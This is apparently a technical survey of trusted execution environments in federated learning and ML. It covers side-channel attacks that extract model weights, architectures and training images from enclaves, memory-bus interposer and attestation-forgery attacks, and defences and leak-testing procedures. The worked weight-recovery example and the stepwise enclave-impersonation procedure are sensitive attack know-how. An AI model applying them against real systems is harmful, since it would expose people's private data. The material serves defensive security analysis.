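Ghareh Chamani and Papadopoulos argue that the enclaves leak nothing because they read their data in sequence. In the version with one enclave, whether this holds depends on how the program subtracts the random numbers. Each sum covers a particular group of people, and if the program looked up only their random numbers, the memory addresses it read would reveal who is in the group. The active party, which runs the machine, could then work out the order again. Preventing this would require reading everyone's random numbers for each sum and selecting the right ones with conditional moves, which would take longer.

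### Server enclaves at Google and Meta

Google's system separates the enclave that controls the decryption keys, called the ledger, from the enclaves that process data. Before uploading data, a phone checks the ledger's attestation and an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the data and how often. The phone encrypts its data so that only the ledger can decrypt it and attaches the policy. When a processing enclave requests a key, the ledger first checks the enclave's attestation and the policy. The policy limits repeated use because an operator could otherwise run the same analysis many times and average out the noise.

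*Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes how Gboard used the system to find 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes the system's use in the Recorder app for Pixel phones, with a language model inside the TEE. Both applications produce statistics, but Eichner and colleagues designed the system for federated learning too.

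Meta also uses enclaves for statistics. In *Federated Analytics in Practice*, Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues (2024) tested their system on nearly 100 million Android phones. The next table compares how Meta's and Google's researchers treat side channels.

| Source | Hardware | Treatment of side channels |
|---|---|---|
| Huba and colleagues, Meta | Intel SGX | Assume that nobody can reach the enclave's data except through its intended interface |
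| Srinivas and colleagues, Meta | Intel SGX | Trust the manufacturer to build the TEE correctly and do not discuss side channels |
| Eichner and colleagues, Google | AMD SEV-SNP | Put them out of scope and include no specific protection in their own software, as of March 2025 |
| Van Overveldt and Ramage, Google | AMD SEV-SNP | List them among the risks of current TEEs |
| Gascón and Raykova, Google | A TEE combined with cryptography | Expect researchers to find new ones and add cryptography for that reason |

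The leak described in OLIVE could also occur in Meta's statistics system. Each phone sends pairs of a category and a number, and the enclave adds each number to the total for its category. Unless the program hides which memory addresses it accesses, they would show which categories a phone reported. But phones connect anonymously, so an attacker would still have to find out whose phone it was.

Eichner and colleagues write that side channels in Google's system might expose the encryption keys, or the noise and intermediate values of a computation. An attacker who learned the noise could subtract it from the published result. The researchers mention oblivious algorithms as a possible defence and point out that general methods for hiding memory accesses add significant overhead.

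OLIVE's sorting method might not be enough on the AMD processors that Google uses. Eichner and colleagues note that these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the host can see whether a write has changed the value at an address. When the sorting program compares two pairs and leaves them in place, their encrypted contents could stay the same. An attacker who saw whether they changed at every comparison could reconstruct the original order of the list, even though the addresses reveal nothing.

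Gascón and Raykova's protocol limits the damage from such leaks by keeping individual contributions encrypted even inside the TEE. The server can decrypt only the total, and only with help from small groups of phones after noise has been added. Google plans to use the protocol to measure how well Android's SafetyCore service detects unwanted content. That application also collects statistics, and the researchers are still working on extending the method to other computations.

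## Checking an enclave for leaks that software can observe

A host that controls the operating system or hypervisor schedules the enclave and manages its memory, although it cannot decrypt that memory. Researchers have used this control to extract weights, architectures and training images from neural networks that a TEE was supposed to protect.

### Watching pages and single instructions

SGX leaves the operating system in charge of memory pages, which are 4 KB each, so the host can block access to pages to learn which ones the enclave uses. This is called a controlled-channel attack. It has almost no noise, but it is coarse, because once the host restores access to a page, it cannot tell whether the enclave uses that page once or a hundred times.

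Single-stepping lets the host count the instructions an enclave runs on each page. SGX-Step, an open-source attack tool, sets the processor's timer to interrupt the enclave after each instruction, and the host then checks which pages the enclave used. The host cannot see the exact address within a page, but if a function runs fewer instructions for some inputs than for others, the count reveals information about the input.

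### Solving for weights through the activation function

In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) used instruction counts to recover weights from an SGX enclave. They targeted the exponential function, which sigmoid, tanh and several other activation functions use. The version in SGX's standard library takes different paths for different inputs. For inputs above 88.72, the result is too large to store, and the function stops after 17 instructions. For inputs below −103.97, the result is too small, and the function stops after 18. Inputs between these thresholds take longer.

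The function's input is the neuron's weighted sum, so an attacker can search for a network input that puts this sum exactly on a threshold. Suppose a neuron has one secret weight w and a secret bias b. The attacker tries the input 20 and sees the short path, then tries 5 and sees a longer one. They keep halving the range until the search settles at 10. A second search, among negative inputs, settles at −14.086. The attacker now has two equations:

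10w + b = 88.72

−14.086w + b = −103.97

Subtracting the second from the first gives 24.086w = 192.69, so w is 8 and b is 8.72. A neuron with 11 inputs has 12 unknowns, so the attacker needs 12 equations.

Spielman and colleagues tested the attack on a small network for predicting insurance costs, with 11 inputs and 100 neurons in its first layer. They recovered all 1,200 weights and biases in that layer. The average error was below 1% after 20 search steps per weight or bias, or about 24,000 runs in total, plus some runs to find good starting points. The worst individual error was about 450% after 20 steps and 26% after 25. The attacker must be able to submit any numbers they like as inputs, but doesn't need the network's output or physical access to the machine.

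The first layer of this network used the plain exponential as its activation function, which is unusual. A second test used sigmoid, and the attack still worked because TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library for small devices, has its own shortcut for sigmoid inputs above about 16.6. The average error fell below 1% after 25 steps. Deeper layers were harder to attack because sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1, which gives the attacker little influence over the sums in the next layer. Spielman and colleagues found inputs that put second-layer neurons on a threshold, but could not tell whether the sum was positive or negative, so they could not solve for the weights.

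The first layer is also the one that Pelta hides to keep the input gradient secret. But Spielman and colleagues tested SGX, while Pelta uses TrustZone, and an attacker can already find the weights more easily from the outputs that Pelta exposes. The attack would be more useful against a design that keeps every output inside the enclave. It requires the weights to stay the same for thousands of runs, so it suits a finished model better than one in training.

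Whether a program leaks in this way depends on details its developer may never see. Spielman and colleagues examined several machine-learning libraries:

| Library | ReLU | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Lite for microcontrollers, in SGX | Safe with the default compiler setting, leaks without optimisation | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| TensorFlow on a CPU | Safe | Safe | Safe |
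| PyTorch | Safe | Leaks | Safe only if the processor reports support for AVX vector instructions |

"Safe" here means only that the instructions and memory accesses do not depend on the input. The PyTorch result for softmax may not hold inside SGX because an enclave typically relies on the untrusted host to report which instructions the processor supports. The host could falsely report that AVX is unavailable, which would make the library use the leaky version.

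A leak in a ReLU implementation reveals less than a leak in an exponential because the ReLU's only threshold is zero. A neuron with weight 3 and bias −6 crosses zero at the input 2, and so does one with weight 6 and bias −12. The attacker therefore learns the proportions between a neuron's weights and bias but not their scale.

### Reading the architecture and copying decision trees

Single-stepping can also reveal a model's architecture. In *DNN Latency Sequencing* (2026), Park, Kong and colleagues measured how long each instruction took in an SGX enclave. One instruction's time gives little information, but a long sequence of times identifies the function being executed. A neural network trained on such sequences converts the measurements into a list of functions, which reveals the model's layers because different types of layer call different functions.

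A second model then counts how often the loops in each function repeat. For example, the function that adds biases in a fully connected layer runs its loop once per output. If the attacker sees the loop body run three times, the layer has three outputs.

Park and colleagues trained the attack on 300 randomly generated networks and tested it on 100 others for each of three libraries. On average, they recovered 97.3% of the architectural details with Darknet, 96.4% with TensorFlow Lite and 93.6% with ONNX Runtime. The attacker must know which library and version the enclave runs. The researchers averaged 50 recordings of each target to reduce noise.

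They then used the recovered architectures to compute adversarial examples with FGSM. These fooled a LeNet classifier 57.8% of the time, compared with 2–34% for examples computed on other architectures. On VGG-7, a seven-layer image model, the rates were 83.4% with the recovered architecture and 40–46% with others. The experiment used the same clothing data set for training and testing, so an attacker with less suitable data might do worse. Federated clients already know the architecture, so they gain nothing from this attack. It matters more to a company that wants to keep its design secret.

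Decision trees are an obvious target because different inputs take different branches. *TrEEStealer* (Sander, Rabich and colleagues, 2026) uses side channels specific to TEEs to copy trees held in an enclave. It reports more faithful copies and greater efficiency than earlier attacks, without strong assumptions about the tree's structure or how detailed its answers are. Systems such as SecureBoost also produce decision trees, so putting their finished models in an enclave would not be enough to keep them secret.

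### How repeated values show in encrypted memory

A constant-time program uses the same instructions and memory addresses whatever its data. This stops the attack on activation functions, but the contents of encrypted memory can still leak information. Many TEEs encrypt each 16-byte block of memory as

c = ENC(m ⊕ T(P)) ⊕ T(P)

where m is the block's contents, P is its physical address, T(P) is a number computed from the address, ENC is encryption with a secret key, and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. The same contents at two different addresses normally give different ciphertexts, but the same contents at one address always give the same ciphertext. Processor designers accept this because it lets the processor decrypt any block independently. A counter that changed the result at every write would take up extra memory.

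*Cipherfix* (Wichelmann, Pätschke and colleagues, 2022) points out that constant-time code does not prevent this leak. The host can tell from the ciphertext whether a routine has swapped two values, as it can with OLIVE's sorting method.

Neural networks produce many repeated values because ReLU turns every negative number into zero. Suppose a program writes the outputs of a ReLU to one address, which initially contains zero. The table uses two characters to represent the whole ciphertext.

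| Write | Weighted sum | Value written | Ciphertext | Compared with the previous ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | e4 | |
| 1 | −1.2 | 0 | e4 | Same |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 9b | Different |
| 3 | −0.4 | 0 | e4 | Different |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 57 | Different |
| 5 | −3.0 | 0 | e4 | Different |

The first write leaves the ciphertext unchanged, so the host knows that the program wrote the value already there. If the host also knows that the memory started at zero, it can recognise e4 at writes 3 and 5 and work out which of the five sums were positive. The host does not learn the values 2.7 or 1.3.

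In practice, four 32-bit floating-point numbers share a 16-byte block. Writing zero over zero still leaves the ciphertext unchanged, but an old ciphertext reappears only if all four numbers return to their old values.

### Recovering training images

These repeats are enough to reconstruct images. In *CipherSteal*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues send their own images to the target network and record whether each memory write changes the ciphertext. They then train a second network to turn these recordings into rough images. When someone else's image enters the target network, the attacker records the writes again and uses the second network to produce a rough version of that image.

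The rough image is missing details that the recording did not capture. The attacker fills them in with a generative model that produces realistic images of the same kind, searching its outputs for one that would look like the rough image if it lost the same details. The attacker does not need the target's architecture or weights.

Yuan and colleagues tested 13 set-ups, which combined six network designs with different data and levels of attacker knowledge. They attacked both training and inference. The success rate exceeded 90% in half of the more than 100 settings. The next table gives results for a small network learning to recognise handwritten digits, when the attacker had other examples of all ten digits. The third column shows how often the target network gave the recovered image the same label as the original. Guessing would give 10%. The last column shows how often a new network,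 trained on the recovered images, agreed with the target network.

| Software | Computation observed | Recovered images with the same label | Agreement of the new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | Forward pass | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| TVM | Forward pass | 97.2% | 98.1% |
| PyTorch | Forward pass | 82.1% | 97.8% |
| PyTorch | Backward pass | 40.4% | 68.1% |
| TensorFlow | Forward pass | 70.5% | 89.6% |
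| TensorFlow | Backward pass | 55.1% | 97.3% |

The backward pass, which computes the gradients, leaked information about the training images, but the forward pass leaked more. Protecting only the gradient computation would therefore leave the larger leak. Glow and TVM, which compile a network into a standalone program, probably leaked more than PyTorch and TensorFlow because their compact programs reuse the same memory more often.

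The attack also worked on more complex images. To test it on a face-recognition network, the researchers compared each recovered training photograph with 100 candidates, including the original. The original was the closest match 88% of the time with Glow and 71% with PyTorch, although the attacker had no other photographs of the same people.

The evidence that the recording method works on a real machine is weaker. In eight of the 13 set-ups, Yuan and colleagues emulated the recording by running the network under Intel Pin, a program-analysis tool, because SEV-Step, the tool they had intended to use to single-step AMD virtual machines, did not work with current firmware. The other five set-ups used CipherLeak, an existing tool that records only the last write to each page. With PyTorch, the target labelled 67% of recovered training digits correctly, and the closest match was the correct face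 49% of the time. These five set-ups also used larger networks, so the drop is not due to the tool alone.

The attacker has to record the target network beforehand, but those recordings remain useful after small weight changes. The attack still worked after fine-tuning had changed about 80% of the weights. An attacker might therefore be able to record the network once and then observe several rounds of federated fine-tuning, although the researchers did not test this.

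### From stolen images to adversarial examples

Yuan and colleagues next trained a substitute network on the recovered training images and used it to compute adversarial examples with PGD. The first two result columns show how often the examples caused any error, and the last two show how often they produced the attacker's target label ("0" for digits and "benign" for chest X-rays).

| Target and attacker's data | Any error, Square Attack | Any error, stolen images | Chosen label, Square Attack | Chosen label, stolen images |
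|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, all ten known | 0% | 37.8% | 0% | 32.0% |
| Digits, only 0–4 known | 0% | 33.7% | 0% | 29.7% |
| Digits 0–4, only 5–9 known | 0% | 21.7% | 0% | 22.2% |
| Chest X-rays, only benign ones known | 18.9% | 97.5% | 0% | 12.0% |

The increase from 0 to about 30% for digits looks dramatic partly because the Square Attack had only 20 queries, far too few for a trial-and-error method. The changes to the images could also be large, up to 0.3 in brightness on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1.

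Even so, the attacker in the experiment did both things that gradient protection is supposed to prevent. The attacker obtained training images without reading a parameter gradient, and computed adversarial examples without reading the target's input gradient. An enclave could therefore keep every gradient secret and still prevent neither harm.

### Generating substitute weights

*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same leak to copy what a network does. The attacker trains networks for many small tasks, such as telling cats from ships, and records ciphertexts from them. The attacker then uses the tasks and recordings to train a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. Given a recording of an unknown network, the hypernetwork generates weights for a substitute that performs the same task. The attacker needs to know what kind of input the target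 takes, but does not have to query it.

The substitutes achieved 77–97% accuracy on new test data, mostly on two-class tasks, where guessing gives 50%. One recording was enough for a two-class task. A ten-class task needs at least ten recordings, and a simple substitute reached only 68–73%. Taking a majority vote among 21 substitutes generated from the same recordings raised this to 91–94%. As in CipherSteal, the researchers simulated SEV-Step with Intel Pin for all but the largest networks.

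The generated weights differ from the target's because many sets of weights can perform the same task. An attacker therefore cannot recover a training step's parameter gradient by subtracting one generated set from another. The attacker can compute input gradients on the substitute and try the resulting adversarial examples on the target, though Yuan and colleagues did not test this.

In a membership inference test on balanced sets of training and other images, the substitutes identified members with about 66% accuracy for handwritten digits and 57–58% for CIFAR-10. The same attack with the target's real weights reached 80–81% and 67%, respectively. The substitutes were trained without the target's training data, so the information must have come through the ciphertext.

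### Which hosts can see what

Page accesses and single-stepping affect several products, but host software can read ciphertext on only some of them.

| Product | Page accesses and single-stepping | Ciphertext visible to host software |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Demonstrated | No, even with full privileges |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Demonstrated | Yes, unless ciphertext hiding is on |
| Intel TDX | Demonstrated | No, reads from outside return zeros |

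Park and colleagues also cite attacks that used fine-grained interrupts against TrustZone. On SGX and TDX, an attacker needs physical access to get the ciphertext, for example by attaching a device to the memory bus.

### Countermeasures and their gaps

Constant-time activation functions remove the leak that Spielman and colleagues used. A developer can replace branches with conditional moves or vector instructions, as in the oblivious algorithms for aggregation. However, some floating-point instructions take longer on certain values, so a program without branches may still leak through timing. Latency sequencing also still works, because a network with more layers does more work whether or not its code branches on secrets.

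Limiting an enclave's inputs also helps. If it accepts only pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker may be unable to push a neuron's sum past the 88.72 threshold. Spielman and colleagues recommend such limits only in addition to secure code, because a slower search might find other thresholds closer to zero.

Intel's AEX-Notify makes single-stepping unreliable. After an interrupt, it runs a small routine inside the enclave that loads the pages the program is about to use, so the host can no longer stop the program after exactly one instruction. It does not hide page faults, and it requires a recent processor and software that switches it on. Park and colleagues found that most frameworks for building enclaves did not support it.

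Cipherfix counters the ciphertext leak by combining each secret value with a new random mask before writing it to memory. For example, a program that writes 00000000 twice might use the masks 01011010 and 11000011. Combining zero with a mask gives the mask, so the program writes two different values and the ciphertext changes. The program stores each mask separately and uses it to unmask the value after reading it back into a register.

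An eight-bit mask has only 256 possible values, so Wichelmann and colleagues expect a repeat after about 16 writes. One version of Cipherfix therefore widens small writes. With 32-bit masks, the same calculation gives a repeat after about 65,000 writes. The basic version needs two extra buffers as large as the data, one for the masks and one to mark which bytes are secret, and turns each read into three.

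Cipherfix finds secret data by following it through the program during test runs, so it can skip writes that contain nothing secret, which are most of the writes in a cryptographic program. It would skip fewer in a neural network, where nearly every intermediate value depends on the weights or the training data. Wichelmann and colleagues evaluated Cipherfix on cryptographic libraries, and its overhead for training a network is unknown. Its protection also depends on the program already being constant-time and on the operating system inside the virtual machine protecting saved registers. Without that register protection, the host could interrupt the program, wait for the system to write the registers to memory, and compare their ciphertexts.

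Yuan and colleagues suggest changes for neural networks that would add less overhead. A program could fill unused memory with random values, so that the zeros ReLU writes no longer match what was there before. It could also combine neighbouring operations to write fewer intermediate results, or add a little random noise to each result before writing it. Networks tolerate small errors, but the noise has to change the stored numbers while preserving accuracy. The researchers did not test these defences.

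Ciphertext hiding, available only on AMD's newer server processors, stops host software from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. It blocks the usual way of recording these traces and requires no changes to the program. It does not hide page accesses or instruction timing, or stop someone from reading the memory bus.

### Testing a build

An evaluator should test the finished program, with the same compiler settings and libraries that users will run, because either can introduce a leak. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

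1. Fix everything except the secret under test. To test whether training data leak, reset the weights, random seed and batch order before each run and change only one training example.
2. Run the same example several times. Differences between these runs come from other causes, such as the order in which parallel threads finish, and would otherwise look like leaks.
3. Record the pages and the number of instructions in the forward and backward passes, then compare runs with different examples. Include extreme inputs, because ordinary images may never push an activation function past its thresholds.
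4. Repeat the test with every version of the mathematical functions that the host could make the program choose, including those for processors without vector instructions.
5. Record every memory write and note whether it changes the stored value. Compare these records address by address.
6. Repeat the test on the real processor, with its current firmware and protections switched on.

Step 5 follows the method that Yuan and colleagues used to find leaks in machine-learning libraries. Suppose three writes to one address give "same, different, same" for one image and "same, different, different" for another. The third write depends on the image, so the evaluator can look up the instruction that made it. The comparison is straightforward when the network writes to the same addresses in the same order for every input. In an early-exit or mixture-of-experts model, the order can change with the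 input, so the evaluator has to align the records first.

Random masks or noise make the records differ even when the image stays the same. The evaluator then needs to apply a statistical test, such as TVLA, to how often each write leaves the ciphertext unchanged.

An evaluator can judge how serious a leak is by training a reconstruction attack on some of the records and testing it on the rest. If the attack has to pick the right photograph out of 100, a success rate of about 1% would be no better than guessing. The 49% that Yuan and colleagues achieved for faces with CipherLeak would indicate a serious leak. A low success rate is less conclusive, because a better attack might extract more from the same records. Emulated recordings are useful for finding leaks during development, but they can contain more detail than a real host could capture, so a report should state which tool produced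 each result.

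## Judging physical access, attestation and GPU protection

AMD's ciphertext hiding stops host software from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory, but someone who can open the server can still record the encrypted data on the wires between the processor and the memory modules. An attacker can also target remote attestation, the signed report that a client uses to check which program will receive its gradients. An attacker who can forge that report does not need to find a leak in the program.

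### Recording encrypted memory

Researchers published three physical attacks on TEEs in autumn 2025. All three use an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Memory | What the device does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records encrypted traffic | An SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Makes different addresses lead to the same place in memory | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory |
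| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records encrypted traffic | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

The Hacker News (2025) reports that the WireTap attack extracted its key from a machine with fully trusted status, so a client checking that machine would have seen nothing wrong. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) describes WireTap and Battering RAM as specific to third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory. The TEE.fail attack extended the passive method to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6.

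*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports equipment costs of under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work. The attack works because equal values at the same address produce equal ciphertext. A signing program picks values from a table according to successive pieces of a secret number. If the table has four entries, each choice corresponds to two bits of the secret. An observer who can match the recorded ciphertexts to the second entry and then the fourth learns the bits 01 and 11. On Intel's processors, one signing operation was enough to recover an attestation key.

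The result for AMD was narrower. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptographic library, inside a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor that supports ciphertext hiding, but they did not extract AMD's own attestation keys. Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory, where an interposer can observe them, while AMD's separate security processor signs SEV-SNP attestation reports.

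None of the three attacks targeted a neural network, but recording the memory bus gives an attacker the kind of ciphertext that CipherSteal used to reconstruct a network's input images. Capturing enough of it would probably be harder than capturing a key, because the TEE.fail equipment observed one memory channel and the Intel servers spread their data over at least 16 channels. A key fits in a few memory blocks that the attacker can follow on one channel, but a network's activations would normally occupy many blocks.

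Intel has indicated that a microcode update, which changes the processor's internal instructions, cannot alter the memory encryption, so software cannot remove the cause. Earlier SGX chips for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because their encryption changed with every write. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) notes that Intel discontinued that version partly for performance reasons and concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is unrealistic.

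### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than one leaked secret

If an attacker steals the key that protects one client's connection to an enclave, they can read that client's update. A stolen attestation key lets them impersonate the enclave itself. In a system like OLIVE, the attack would work as follows:

1. The attacker sets up an ordinary computer with no TEE and directs clients to it.
2. They write a report containing the hash of the approved aggregation program, which clients already know, and a public encryption key of their own.
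3. They sign the report with the stolen key.
4. The client finds a valid signature and the expected hash, so it encrypts its gradient with the attacker's public key.
5. The attacker decrypts the gradient and can run gradient inversion on it.

Oblivious sorting and constant-time activation functions would not help, because the program that contains them never runs. The attacker can use an attestation key from any machine that the client's software accepts, including a machine bought for the purpose, and so does not have to break into the real server.

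Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on working systems. They forged TDX reports for dstack, a toolkit for running applications in confidential virtual machines, and broke the guarantees of applications that depended on it. They also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose enclaves all share one master key. Extracting one enclave's private key gave them that master key, so they did not need to forge anything.

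### Forging reports without touching the machine

Physical security does not help against a host that can forge attestation reports in software. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that this is possible on SEV-SNP. The attacker controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's start-up firmware, both of which AMD's threat model treats as untrusted. The attacker misconfigures the connections inside the processor, which stops AMD's security processor from correctly setting up the table that keeps the host out of a virtual machine's memory.

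This enabled two attacks. The first replaced the measurement of a modified virtual machine with that of an approved one, so the security processor issued a report for the approved version. It worked every time. The second switched on debug mode, which lets the host read and change the virtual machine's memory, after the machine had passed attestation. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and the virtual machine could not detect the failures. Over 1,006 trials, the second attack took 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds on average.

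The second attack is a particular problem for federated learning. A client that checks the server before the first round would get an accurate report, but the operator could then switch on debug mode and read every later update.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), published on 14 April, lists firmware fixes that AMD had released to manufacturers some months before. The summary mentions only some Zen 5 products, but the list covers older series too. A client can confirm that a server has the fix by checking the SNP firmware version during attestation:

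| EPYC processor series | Minimum SNP version | Fix released |
|---|---|---|
| 7003 | 29 (hexadecimal 1D), with mitigation bit 4 | 2 December 2025 |
| 8004 and 9004 | 28 (hexadecimal 1C) | 15 December 2025 |
| 9005 | 5 | 26 November 2025 |

AMD rated the flaw 5.9 out of 10, but that score reflects only a loss of integrity. Schlüter and colleagues could also read the virtual machine's memory, so the score understates the risk to the confidentiality of gradients.

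A client also has to know where the firmware's version number comes from. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the firm's review of Meta's service for running language models on private messages. Old, compromised firmware could have misstated its patch level, and WhatsApp would have accepted the false value. Meta now takes the version from a certificate signed by AMD, which the firmware cannot forge, and the app rejects versions below a set minimum.

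After Fabricked, *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, May 2026) described another way for a hypervisor to misdirect the security processor's memory accesses, this time to make it write values the attacker chooses. AMD accepted that attack as within scope too. There is no equivalent result for Intel TDX, but Schlüter and colleagues could not test it because Intel does not document the relevant checks. An earlier Google Project Zero review looked at malicious start-up firmware on TDX and found no weakness.

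### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

A client can receive a genuine, up-to-date attestation report and still send its gradients to the wrong place. Clients usually connect through Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. In the opening handshake, the two sides agree on encryption keys and the server normally proves its identity with a certificate. Some systems replace that certificate with the attestation report.

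*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that clients of such systems check the server's software but not its identity. An attacker can therefore divert the connection to any machine that runs the same program in a TEE. Suppose a hospital wants to send updates to an aggregation server in a guarded data centre. The attacker runs the same aggregation program on a server at home and redirects the hospital's traffic there. The attestation report is accurate and the hash matches, but the attacker can attach an interposer to the machine. One compromised TEE anywhere could endanger every such connection.

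In a relay attack, the attacker has obtained the temporary private key that a genuine enclave uses in its handshakes, perhaps because the enclave leaked it or generated it from poor random numbers. When a client connects, the attacker forwards the request to a genuine enclave and passes the enclave's report back. Clients often include a fresh random number, called a nonce, to prove that a report is new, but this does not stop the attack because the attacker forwards the nonce too. Tying the report to the enclave's public key does not stop it either, because the attacker holds the matching private key.

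Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) proved that seven ways of tying an attestation report to a TLS handshake are insecure, in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF. The resulting vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity score of 7.5, higher than Fabricked's. The confidential-computing software makers Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems and Privasys have published advisories. In September 2026 the draft listed Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI service as still vulnerable. In a talk also titled *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar points out that the extensive Trail of Bits review had not found the relay attack on Meta's service.

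The proposed remedy is to attest after the handshake and include in the report a value derived from the connection's secret keys. An enclave at the other end of a relay does not share those keys, so its report would not match. Privasys switched to this approach in September. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the current connection without changes to the application or its TLS library. Its designers tested it on Hygon processors, which have their own form of confidential virtual machine.

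### Checking who owns the machine

Since physical attacks require access to the hardware, a client can reduce the risk by accepting only machines in places it trusts. Sakurai's TEE Anchor does this using each processor's identification number. The organisation that runs a data centre signs a certificate for each of its processors, and the client checks that the processor in the attestation evidence has such a certificate.

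For example, a cloud provider might certify processors 101 and 102. An attacker could extract the attestation key from processor 900, which they own, and forge a report. The manufacturer's certificate for that key identifies processor 900, which the provider has not certified, so the client would reject the report even though its signature is valid.

The check added about 5 milliseconds in tests on TDX and SGX. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate when it sells a machine or discovers an attack, without waiting for the manufacturer. AMD and Intel have similar schemes, but AMD's is meant for cloud providers and Intel's covers only its own processors. Other designs rely on a separate security chip, whose signed reports took 300 to 550 milliseconds in one study.

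TEE Anchor assumes that nobody inside the organisation attacks its machines. It also cannot detect Fabricked, because the forged report comes from a processor that the provider owns. A client therefore has to check the firmware version as well as the owner.

### When physical attacks are out of scope

In its announcement on TEE.fail, Intel repeats that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigation. As a result, TEE.fail has no CVE number, and an organisation that tracks risks through CVE lists would miss it.

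Manufacturers sometimes fix flaws outside their threat models. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes an attack that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor. AMD released updates anyway, as an additional layer of defence. It could fix that flaw with new firmware, but replacing the memory encryption requires new hardware.

Whether the exclusion is acceptable depends on who holds the machine and whom the TEE is supposed to keep out.

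A cloud operator that uses TEEs to protect itself against hacked host software or a dishonest remote administrator can reasonably accept the exclusion of physical attacks. Guards, cameras and locked racks restrict physical access, and few employees need to handle the servers. The exclusion is much harder to accept when the operator promises that it cannot read its users' data, because the operator itself controls physical access to the servers.

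Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper updated in October 2026, includes protection from the infrastructure's owner and anyone else with physical access in its definition of a TEE, which is more than AMD offers. The paper lists memory encryption and data-centre security among its defences against physical attacks. TEE.fail showed that memory encryption alone is not enough on the type of AMD processor Meta uses, although the attack was demonstrated on only one generation.

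Meta's routing system provides a different kind of protection by making it harder to target a particular user. Requests pass through an outside company's relay, which hides the user's network address, and Meta chooses the server without knowing who is asking. An insider with an interposer on one server could therefore read some people's messages but could not easily choose whose. Federated learning could use the same method to make one client's gradients harder to target, though it would not protect clients who happened to reach the compromised server.

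Meta also treats attacks on its attestation method as out of scope, assuming they would require collusion with hardware vendors. The Fabricked attack forged SEV-SNP reports without collusion, so that assumption held only for servers with patched firmware.

Someone who rents a server must decide whether to trust its owner. With an established provider, the main risk left after checking ownership and firmware is an insider attack. On networks where anyone can join by presenting a valid attestation report, the operator may have physical access and a financial reason to attack, so a TEE is weak evidence of safety. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, advises users not to run on shared infrastructure operated by providers they cannot trust. It instead recommends confidential computing as an extra protection on dedicated hardware.

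Whether a phone design can reasonably exclude physical attacks depends on whom it protects. If TrustZone protects the owner's gradients from malware, the exclusion is reasonable, since malware cannot attach a probe. Pelta and DarkneTZ also have to keep secrets from the owner, who can open the phone at home and take as long as they like. A design whose main attacker is the owner must therefore include physical access in its threat model. The 2025 interposer attacks targeted servers, so they do not show how hard the same attack would be on a phone.

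### How confidential GPUs work

A confidential GPU, which works only as an extension of a confidential virtual machine, removes the need to split a model or disguise its layers. Meta's white paper describes the process for an Nvidia H100 attached to an SEV-SNP virtual machine:

1. The GPU checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware, measures the firmware as it starts, and locks debugging interfaces and performance counters.
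2. The virtual machine requests a signed report from the GPU and compares it with Nvidia's reference values. If they differ, the virtual machine shuts down.
3. Once the report has passed this check, Nvidia's driver inside the virtual machine sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU.
4. The virtual machine sends the model and data through the encrypted channel.

In this arrangement, a client can rely on the GPU because the client has verified the program that checks it. If the CPU's report is false, the client has no reason to believe that anyone checked the GPU. Chuang and colleagues exploited this without breaking the GPU's own security. They combined a forged TDX report with a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer, and their workloads passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

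The protection also varies along the path that the data take:

| Where the data are | Protection with an H100 |
|---|---|
| The virtual machine's main memory | Encrypted, but equal values at one address give equal ciphertext |
| The PCIe link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, with a check for tampering |
| GPU memory | Unencrypted, but the hardware blocks access by the host |
| NVLink connections between GPUs | Unencrypted |

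Meta acknowledges that someone might read GPU memory by using an interposer or by cooling the chips so they keep their contents after losing power. It considers these attacks difficult because the memory sits in the same package as the processor and runs at very high speed.

### The cost of encrypted transfers

An H100 computes on unencrypted data, so protection adds work mainly when data cross the PCIe link. A language model with eight billion weights takes up 16 GB at two bytes per weight, but it crosses the link only once, when the server loads it. A 1,000-token prompt then adds about 4 KB at four bytes per token. Inference should therefore lose little speed if the whole model stays on the GPU, and more if the server keeps moving parts of it in and out.

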